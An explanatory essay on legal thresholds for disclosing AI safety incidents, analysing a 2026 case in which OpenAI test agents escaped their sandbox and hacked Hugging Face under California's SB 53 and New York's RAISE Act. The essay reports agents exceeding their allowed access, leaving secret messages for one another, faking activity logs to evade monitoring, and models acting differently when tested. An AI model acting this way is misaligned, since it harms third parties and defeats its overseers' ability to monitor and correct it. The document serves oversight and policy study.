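# When an AI safety development must be disclosed: materiality thresholds for incidents, capability jumps and evaluation findings

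## Disclosure duties and what "material" means

A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to give someone information they lack. Banks owe such duties to their supervisors, drug makers to medicines agencies and listed companies to their shareholders. Lawmakers have recently extended them to developers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act already require reports of certain serious events, and laws similar to California's take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta found no US federal law that clearly requires a company to report a model's escape from its test environment (*AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

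### What only the developer can see

Once a product is on sale, users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. A model that only the developer's staff can use gets none of this outside scrutiny. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that regulators therefore cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how staff use them. US nuclear inspectors, by contrast, work on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

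Internal use means a developer's own use of a model, released or unreleased, but definitions in the literature differ on whether released models count. Kwon and Casper include only systems that nobody outside the company can access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can buy the same model. The broader definition is more useful here because a model on public sale may run in-house with fewer safeguards and with permission to change the company's code.

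In 2026 outsiders often learned of events weeks or months late. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and it did so by writing to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google disclosed this almost two months later, when a newspaper asked. Fischer and Presta describe both cases. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, an Anthropic model under test filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August, and the public learned of this in October.

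Sometimes the developer does not know about an incident either. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) recounts that after OpenAI's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, developers soon identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. A duty to report does not help when the company has failed to notice the event.

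### The five elements of a duty

Every disclosure duty has a trigger, a threshold, a recipient, a deadline and someone who decides whether the event reaches the threshold. The data breach notice under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a common example.

| Element | What it settles | Data breach notice under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event or finding starts the duty | A breach of personal data |
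| Threshold | How serious the event must be | Any breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk |
| Recipient | Who gets the information | The data protection authority |
| Deadline | How fast | Within 72 hours of becoming aware, where feasible; after that, with reasons for the delay |
| Judge | Who applies the threshold | The company, with a later check by the authority |

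Suppose an online shop discovers that an intruder has copied its customer list. The shop must judge for itself whether the theft could hurt anyone. If the list holds names and card numbers, it clearly could, and the shop has 72 hours to notify the authority once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. The EU's regulation (2016) lets it send the details in phases, so it need not know everything by then. If the shop instead loses a laptop with securely encrypted contents, and still has the key and a copy of the data, it usually does not have to notify anyone. It must still keep a record of the loss so that the authority can check its judgement.

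The shop has a separate duty to tell its customers, which applies only if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. One event can therefore require a report to an authority but to no one else.

The wording of a disclosure threshold can greatly affect what companies report. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach laws, and companies then did not disclose breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed this loophole, according to research cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026). The European threshold is under negotiation. The Council of the EU, which represents member states, has proposed longer deadlines and a review of which breaches require notice, but no obligation had changed by early November 2026, according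 to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026).

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) divides the duty differently, into the addressee, the trigger, the timeframe and the consequence of not reporting. Its survey of serious incident reporting produced 105 records, of which 27 were provisions that impose or recommend some duty and 78 were confirmed absences of any such provision. The scheme covers penalties, which affect whether companies comply, but it treats the threshold as part of the trigger and has no separate element for who decides whether it has been met. The AI disputes of 2026 have mostly been about those two points, since everyone agreed that something had happened but not on whether it was serious enough or who got to decide.

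### Three kinds of threshold

Lawmakers can tie the threshold to harm that has already happened. The EU AI Act mostly does this in its definition of a "serious incident", which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions and finds that most policy definitions also require actual harm, while some incident databases also include events that could have caused it.

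Harm thresholds are attractive partly because lawmakers can put numbers on them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers computer failures at financial firms, considers whether an incident affected more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients, lasted over 24 hours, reached two or more member states or cost more than €100,000. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, prefer graduated figures like these both to vague wording such as "serious harm" and to California's far higher numbers.

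A threshold can instead turn on risk that an event has revealed, whether or not anyone has come to harm. Public health has the plainest case. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, any occurrence of smallpox requires notification, however few people are ill. Gomez and colleagues want the same rule for a short list of AI events, including the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and assistance with biological or chemical weapons. Their reasoning is that the developer may see the theft or the dangerous answer but will probably never see the attack that follows, because it happens somewhere else. They would require a report before harm when three conditions hold together:

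- the time for stepping in is short;
- severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts;
- no single party can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself.

Among the AI triggers they examined, only California's clause on models that deceive their own developer currently works without confirmed harm.

The remaining option is to base disclosure on how useful the information would be to the recipient. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) propose that developers report whatever is most likely to update the government's or the public's understanding of risk. They suggest unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. The threshold would change as people learn more. An escape from a test environment might be well worth reporting the first time but routine by the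 fiftieth, once everyone understands how it happens, so they want an agency with power to revise the rules. The drawback is that developers have to guess what others would find surprising, and they could easily guess in a way that lets them avoid reporting.

### Material to whom

In law, information that would change a decision is called *material*. In US tort law, broadly, a fact is material if a reasonable person would give it weight in choosing what to do, or if the speaker has reason to know that this particular recipient would. In securities law, the standard is a reasonable investor, and that test applies to Anthropic's prospectus.

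Whether information is material depends on who receives it, so the same fact can be material to one recipient and useless to another. For example, if a developer learns that its next model can find serious flaws in hospital software, a cybersecurity agency would want to know before release so it can get the flaws fixed. An investor would want to know whether the release will be delayed. The hospital would need the name of the faulty program and might not care which model found the flaws.

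A rule that uses the word "material" without specifying who receives the disclosure leaves the developer to choose the recipient. Kwon and Casper found something similar in the code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act, which requires a developer to reassess a model when its capabilities change materially but lets the developer decide which changes are material.

### Jumps, findings and near misses

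Much of what a developer might have to disclose involves no accident. One example is a capability jump, a gain in a model's ability large enough to change what harm it could do. Say a company's best model breaks into 2 of 50 practice networks in March, and its successor breaks into 35 of them in May. Nothing has happened outside the laboratory, so a law built around incidents would not cover the jump. California does require quarterly summaries of a developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but Kwon and Casper found no rule on which changes call for an update between summaries. A developer could presumably wait until the end of a quarter to report a jump from its first week. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report benchmark scores for internal models at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

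An evaluation finding is a test result that bears on how dangerous a model is, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Capability jumps usually show up as evaluation findings, but a finding can also concern a model's behaviour or a weak safeguard. For example, testers might discover that a model follows its safety rules when it can tell it is being tested but skips some of them when it cannot. This would make the earlier tests less trustworthy, even though the model's measured abilities had not changed.

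A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but caused none, or far less than it could have. For example, an AI agent tidying a test database might find a password for a hospital's live records and order their deletion. The command would fail if the password had expired the day before. Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between realised incidents and near misses as an open problem. If the hospital's staff then spent a week checking that every record was intact, a strict reader could count the lost time as harm.

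### Setting the bar too high or too low

Arnold and Llerena's central complaint about the state laws is that if developers must report only mass casualties or enormous losses, officials will receive reports of events they have already seen on the news. They also object to conditions that nobody can assess at the outset. It may take weeks of investigation to establish whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an incident shows that catastrophic risk has grown, and the purpose of a report is to start that investigation.

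A high threshold could also exclude most of the incidents that safety engineers could learn from. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18 percent did minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1 percent did major harm. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow similar proportions, but if they do, a duty that covers only major harm would miss nearly all of them. It can also miss large harms that consist of many small ones. Gomez and colleagues give the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which at its peak generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each image might rate as a modest harm by itself, and only the total looks severe. EU rules address this by requiring financial firms to add up incidents that share a root cause, but California's law has no such provision.

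The same proportions are also an argument against a low threshold. Wei and Heim cite another estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. At that rate, an agency that handles 20 harm reports a year would also have 6,000 near misses to read, and it could easily leave the important ones unread. How much this matters depends on what each report must contain and who reads it. The state AI laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena argue for this reason that more kinds of events should be reportable, with the narrow definitions kept for more burdensome disclosures.

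Disclosing dangerous detail is mainly a problem when the disclosure is public. A full account of a developer's safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model get around them. News that a company has shifted much of its computing power to internal research could push rivals to speed up their own. Charnock and colleagues think developers can contain most of these risks by publishing high-level summaries and giving the sensitive material to regulators or trusted outside reviewers. They concede that this cannot protect a company from a regulator who dislikes what the material reveals.

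That last worry affects what companies choose to find out. If the duty attaches to the results of risk assessments, and no rule sets a minimum for those assessments, a company can shrink its obligations by testing less, or less rigorously. Arnold and Llerena would therefore pair reporting with minimum requirements, and let companies anonymise and aggregate some of what they report. Wei and Heim describe a similar effect on record-keeping, with firms deliberately documenting less in case the documents turn up in court. In one survey they cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if courts could not obtain them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) applies that lesson to AI, recommending that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends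 that they pilot safe harbours, which legally protect developers who report early and candidly.

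## OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and California's reporting threshold

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack another company. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the state decided that the breach was not one.

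### From the first signs to the public statement

OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble well before the attack. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, which OpenAI published on 26 August 2026, the company's agents began leaving one another unauthorised messages on 12 May, during a training run. In late May an internal team noticed some of this, and also that the agents had internet access they were not supposed to have. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and on 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders who handled it did not realise what the messages meant, and testing resumed.

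The attack followed within days. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the background paper for an August hearing, reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face caught the intruder itself and published a notice on 16 July, but it could not tell whose model was responsible. The notice described the model as "still not known" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

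OpenAI began investigating after a security alert on 19 July and connected its own agents to the attack the next day. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's notice. It called the incident unprecedented and its own findings preliminary. It said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, but did not mention what staff had seen in May.

Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail. OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, and its president, Greg Brockman, had just avoided journalists' questions on the subject. Updates on 28 and 29 July added that the models had got into four accounts on four other services, and that the unreleased model was a research prototype never meant for release. The full report came on 26 August, almost six weeks after Hugging Face's notice.

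OpenAI published all of this voluntarily. California requires a hacked company to reveal a data breach, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that the developer whose models did the hacking had no comparable duty to inform the public. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, so some officials may have known more than the public.

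### The four reportable incidents

SB 53's duty to report incidents covers every frontier developer, including those too small for some of the law's other requirements. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
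2. harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased and did not happen in a test meant to provoke such deception.

The laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition, although New York first signed a broader one that included near misses.

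"Catastrophic risk" has its own definition. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
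- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The first and third categories clearly do not cover the Hugging Face breach, because nobody died or suffered a bodily injury. There is therefore no need to decide the harder question of whether OpenAI had lost control of its models. SB 53 does not define loss of control. John Lindsay, who represented OpenAI at the August hearing, said that the term has technical and legal meanings, and that the company considers whether a model is still working towards the objective it received and whether humans could contain it. A developer could argue that it kept control under the first factor because its models never stopped trying to pass their test. The second factor looks worse for OpenAI, since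 the agents were active on the internet for days before it stopped them.

The breach comes closer to fitting the second category. The models carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. Both acts appear in the definition of catastrophic risk, but the harm fell short of the required scale. SB 53 counts intangible property, so the value of stolen data could go towards the $1 billion threshold, but Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited. Nobody has suggested a figure near $1 billion.

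Whether a developer must report an incident therefore depends heavily on whom its models happen to attack. If the same agents had instead broken into a hospital's network, and a patient had been injured because a monitor stopped working, the third category would probably have applied and OpenAI would have had to report the incident. Yet the models' behavior and OpenAI's own mistakes would have been the same.

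### The deception category

Only the fourth category, which covers deception, can apply when nobody is hurt and losses are small. It is easy to overlook, and the Assembly's background paper, for instance, omits it, describing reportable incidents as those that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The breach has to satisfy every part of the category, and whether it satisfies each one is open to some argument.

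Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the models' behavior might meet the deceptive techniques requirement, since the models had bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But the models might also have simply used every means available to solve the task, and it was not yet clear from public accounts whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

Stronger evidence came in late August. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking a log is deceptive, but the statute also requires that the model use deception *to subvert* the developer's controls or monitoring. A model that gets past a control by exploiting a software flaw may not have deceived anyone. The false log entries would meet this part of the definition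 if they hid the agents from OpenAI's security staff, but might not if they served some other purpose.

Sources disagree about whether the breach occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. KQED reads SB 53 as expressly excluding the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena point out that the test was meant to measure hacking ability on set tasks in a controlled environment, and that as far as they knew, nobody had designed it to provoke an attack on a real company.

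I think the wording favours them.

The exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which here means a model deceiving its developer, so a test of hacking skill does not qualify. If the exclusion covered every evaluation, a developer would never have to report deception it found while testing for something else, even though that is how it is most likely to find it. Some of the conduct also took place in training runs, where the exclusion would not apply.

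**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest part to satisfy. The models' hacking ability raises the potential consequences of their actions, but so do most improvements in AI. The breach itself caused no injuries and little financial loss, so it was far less severe than an event that kills dozens of people.

On the other hand, the statute concerns risk, and an event that harms no one can still reveal a large risk. In its August account, OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and treated it as evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. That description is hard to reconcile with a claim that the breach revealed nothing important about catastrophic risk. But OpenAI did not say that its models could have killed 50 people, and SB 53 gives no baseline for measuring an increase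 in risk. A developer that already believed its models were this dangerous could say that it learned nothing new from the breach.

Overall, the case for reporting was arguable in July and became stronger once METR had described the faked logs.

### The state's finding

At a joint hearing of two Assembly committees on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the state had received any reports under SB 53 (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the reports, did not answer yes or no. He said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He had already told the committees that the state knew of the recent incidents through voluntary public disclosure.

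Snow did not go through the four categories. Bauer-Kahan responded with her own list of thresholds: computing power, spending, injury or death to 50 people, and $1 billion in damage. Neither mentioned deception, the one category that might have applied, so it is unclear from the exchange whether Cal OES had considered it. Earlier in the hearing, Bauer-Kahan said that loss of control must threaten 50 people or $1 billion in damage, but the statute requires only one death or bodily injury.

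The hearing also took place 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their findings. Lindsay told the committees that he could not legally classify the incident until OpenAI had finished its investigation, and offered to follow up afterwards. Cal OES announced its conclusion while OpenAI said it was still collecting the facts.

The office later gave Mission Local a reason, saying that SB 53 was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is true, but it does not settle whether this incident had to be reported. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident the company is the target, but here its own models carried out the attack, and the legislature had specifically listed unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of control among its concerns.

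The breach illustrates Arnold and Llerena's objection to conditions that nobody can assess at the outset. In July it was unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI, and the evidence of faked logs emerged only after outside researchers had examined the agents' behaviour. If the duty to report depends on that evidence, the state learns of the incident after the investigation it might have wanted to influence.

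A developer can reduce this problem by reporting when in doubt, since SB 53 lets it amend the report later. But the first report must explain why the incident qualifies. For the deception category, the developer would have to state in writing that its model had deceived it in a way that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, and few companies would volunteer that when they expect a lawsuit.

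State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it a strong law and that he had worked to produce a meaningful bill that the governor would sign. He later told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. Snow said that Cal OES was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the legislature if changes were needed.

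### When the 15 days began

A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. Nothing known about the Hugging Face breach suggests that the shorter deadline applied.

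SB 53 does not define discovery. Supposing that the breach did qualify, the deadline could have fallen on very different dates:

| Possible date of discovery | What had happened at OpenAI | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team had seen unauthorised messages and internet access | Mid-June |
| 5 July | Security staff were responding to the outage | 20 July |
| 19 July | An alert had flagged suspicious activity | 3 August |
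| 20 July | Staff had connected the agents to the attack | 4 August |
| 26 August | The company had published its full findings | 10 September |

Under the earliest date, the state would have received a report about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. This is possible because the deception category does not require a victim. If the agents were already deceiving OpenAI in May, and if that demonstrated a materially increased risk, the incident had already occurred. But the team that noticed the activity may not have understood it, and SB 53 does not specify whether an engineer's observation counts as the company's discovery or whether someone senior has to know.

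At the other extreme, a developer could argue that it has not discovered a *critical safety incident* until it has confirmed every part of the definition. Under that reading, developers could delay a report by investigating slowly. The most natural discovery date is probably 20 July, when OpenAI knew what had happened to Hugging Face and whose models had done it. A report would then have been due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public.

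Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI said in August that it learned from an alert from its own monitoring on 19 July. California's later complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. Both accounts could be true if the alert revealed suspicious activity and Hugging Face connected it to the breach, but according to OpenAI's timeline, OpenAI made that connection before notifying Hugging Face.

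In either case, the period starts when the developer actually discovers the incident, even if it should have done so sooner. A company that monitors its models poorly can therefore have a later deadline. OpenAI says its monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, but the system was not running on these tests.

Kyla Guru, who represented Anthropic at the hearing, said that news of the breach led the company to review about 141,000 test logs. It found three cases in which its own models had also entered the systems of real organisations. SB 53's reporting section does not require developers to conduct such a review. Guru added that one of the models was not a frontier model, and the law only encourages developers to report incidents involving non-frontier models.

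### What a report would have told the state

A report needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use. OpenAI could have described the incident in one sentence, saying that models in an internal test had reached the internet and entered another company's systems. It would not have had to mention the warning signs in May.

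Arnold and Llerena list many questions that such a report could leave open, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and how quickly it alerted those affected. OpenAI's voluntary publications went much further than the statutory minimum. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that these publications would probably help the state more than anything it would receive under SB 53.

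The public would not have seen the report in any case, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. This secrecy may make companies more candid, but a report to the state would not have warned other developers to check their own tests, as OpenAI's public statement did.

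Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so Hugging Face could in principle have reported the breach itself. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review anyone else's.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary must be anonymised and aggregated, so it may contain little detail if only a handful of companies have filed reports. It covers only critical safety incidents, so the Hugging Face breach, the best-known AI incident of 2026, need not appear in it if Cal OES keeps to its view of the breach.

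### Limits on the outside investigators

Because no report was required, the public depended on OpenAI and the reviewers it chose for information about the breach. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, helped check OpenAI's understanding of what the models had done in OpenAI's network and elsewhere. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, examined the models' behaviour and published their own findings. Lindsay told the hearing that OpenAI had brought in outsiders to avoid evaluating itself.

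Mission Local reports that the terms allowed METR and Redwood to examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

These limits still allowed useful work on the models, including the evidence of deception. But the limits excluded May, when staff first noticed the activity, and 19 to 21 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. The reviewers therefore could not establish when the company discovered the incident, the date that would set the reporting deadline under SB 53. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew, and when, remained an open question.

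### The Attorney General's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has powers that METR and Redwood lacked. He announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI. The suit also accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigations, according to Johnson (*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

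The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its caption. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

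The Attorney General also enforces SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), so Cal OES's view of the threshold may not be final. But the claims in the caption do not depend on the threshold, because a company can mislead the public or create a nuisance whether or not it had a duty to report the incident. A court case could reveal what OpenAI knew in May even if SB 53 never required the company to tell anyone.

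## New York's near-miss definition, signed in 2025 and replaced in 2026

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a law in December 2025 that would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, made some near misses reportable. Hochul signed it on the understanding that the legislature would soon rewrite it, and the version she signed on 27 March 2026 used California's definition instead.

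### What the original act counted as an incident

The New York State Senate bill *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) counts any known case of "critical harm" as a safety incident. Critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that, without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

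The act also lists four kinds of event that need not harm anyone:

- a frontier model acts on its own in a way that no user requested;
- a model's weights escape or leak, or someone steals them, misuses them or gets at them without permission;
- a technical or administrative control fails critically;
- someone uses a frontier model without authorisation.

Any of these would have been reportable if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Large developers, meaning those that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. Penalties would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

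Most of this wording resembles SB 1047, the California Legislature's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which has nearly the same four events and the same 72-hour deadline. SB 1047 sets the threshold for critical harm at mass casualties, without giving a number, or $500 million in damage. It counts unauthorised use only if it causes or materially enables critical harm.

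A smaller difference in wording may matter more. Under SB 1047, an incident must be one that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm, while in New York it only had to provide evidence of an increased risk. Suppose a model escapes from its test network, and its developer shuts it down within the hour and repairs the flaw. New York's wording clearly covers the escape, because it showed the developer that the model was more dangerous than expected. SB 1047's wording may not, because the escape arguably didn't make a catastrophe any more likely, and the repair may have made one less likely.

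### The breach under both definitions

Both texts cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. OpenAI described the research model mainly responsible for the breach as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was probably large enough to be covered. Neither definition excludes evaluations, so the argument over SB 53's exclusion would not have arisen.

New York's act, however, applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. OpenAI is based in San Francisco and Hugging Face in New York, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but the model that attacked Hugging Face was not necessarily operating in New York, since the company's servers may be elsewhere. The unreleased model was also not "deployed", because the act excludes evaluation from that term. The act more clearly covers GPT-5.6 Sol, which also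 took part, if OpenAI was already offering it to New Yorkers.

Two of the four listed events fit the breach well. OpenAI called the models' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks, which suggests that nobody had requested them. OpenAI could reply that the models were acting at a user's request because they were trying to pass a test its staff had set. But by that reasoning, almost any harmful shortcut would count as requested, since most serve a goal that somebody set.

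The models also bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. The act does not define when a control failure is "critical", but this one seems to qualify. OpenAI had reduced the models' other safeguards because it expected the test environment to contain them.

The remaining two events fit poorly, because agents acting outside their test environment is different from model weights leaving the company, and the staff who ran the test had permission to use the models.

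The remaining condition is increased risk. About 1,200 agents found the message board they used to coordinate, and 700 joined the attack, Mission Local reports. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Agents that can organise an attack like this without instructions could presumably do the same to a hospital or a power company. OpenAI could argue that stealing test answers is very different from causing 100 deaths, and that nobody can demonstrate the connection. But New York's definition required only evidence of an increase in risk, whereas SB 53's deception category requires a material increase. The breach very probably met New York's condition, so the main doubt about whether the original act applied is territorial.

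Wiener's claim that SB 1047 would have covered the breach is probably also right, though less clearly. The same two events fit, and the damage figure is half of New York's. But the bill requires the incident itself to increase the risk, and OpenAI could argue that a breach it had contained did not. Wiener could answer that the risk was higher in the days when the agents were loose on the internet, and the bill does not require the increase to last.

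Wiener told Mission Local that there were "multiple state pathways to trigger the bill", so he may have had more than incident reports in mind. SB 1047 also required developers to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down before they could begin training it. From 2026, it required yearly outside audits. These requirements might have exposed OpenAI's weak controls earlier. The bill's ban on using models that posed an unreasonable risk would not have stopped the test, because the ban exempted reasonable evaluation.

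A report under either definition would have been most useful before the attack. Under both texts, the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. OpenAI opened its security incident on 5 July. If it had such facts by then, its report would have been due on 8 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. It already knew of unauthorised messages and unintended internet access, which look like autonomous behaviour and a failed control. It is much less clear whether they were also evidence of an increased risk of mass harm. If the period started only on 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, the report would have been due two days after the company had made this public.

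### Why New York replaced the definition

New York governors often sign a bill in return for a promise of "chapter amendments", a second bill that makes agreed changes to the first. Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless legislators replaced its text with that of California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Her opening proposal copied SB 53 almost word for word, and legislators then negotiated some stronger provisions back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

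The reason Governor Hochul gave in her signing memorandum was that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The quoted passage does not single out the incident definition, although the complaint fits it. Federal pressure may also have made matching California attractive. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) notes that President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws a week before she signed the bill.

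The replacement, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the whole original article and adopts California's four categories. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a breach like OpenAI's would then raise the same dispute over deception in New York.

Some of the 2026 changes broaden the law. The casualty threshold is more than 50 people in the definition of catastrophic risk, down from 100 in the definition of critical harm. The duty to report now covers every frontier developer, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to report. The maximum fines were cut to a tenth of their original amounts, and are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

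Reports will go to DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Its first full-time hire, reported in September, was Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). By mid-November the office had opened registration for large developers, and the Attorney General had announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

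### Whether DIGIT can bring near misses back

New York's DIGIT has a general power to make rules, which California's emergency office lacks under SB 53. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls DIGIT's authority broad, but it is unclear whether DIGIT could use it to restore what the legislature took out.

DIGIT almost certainly cannot redefine "critical safety incident", because the statute defines the term and DIGIT can adopt rules only to "implement" the statute. But the same section lets DIGIT consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. DIGIT could try to use this to create a separate near-miss report under another name.

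A developer that challenged such a rule would have decent arguments. The statute's examples of additional requirements are providing information after a critical safety incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending safety frameworks to the office. None of these adds a new kind of incident. The developer could also point out that legislators repealed a near-miss definition. DIGIT would answer that the examples are expressly not exhaustive and that early warning is one of the act's stated purposes. A rule requiring follow-up information after reportable incidents would probably survive a challenge, but a court could uphold or strike down a general near-miss rule.

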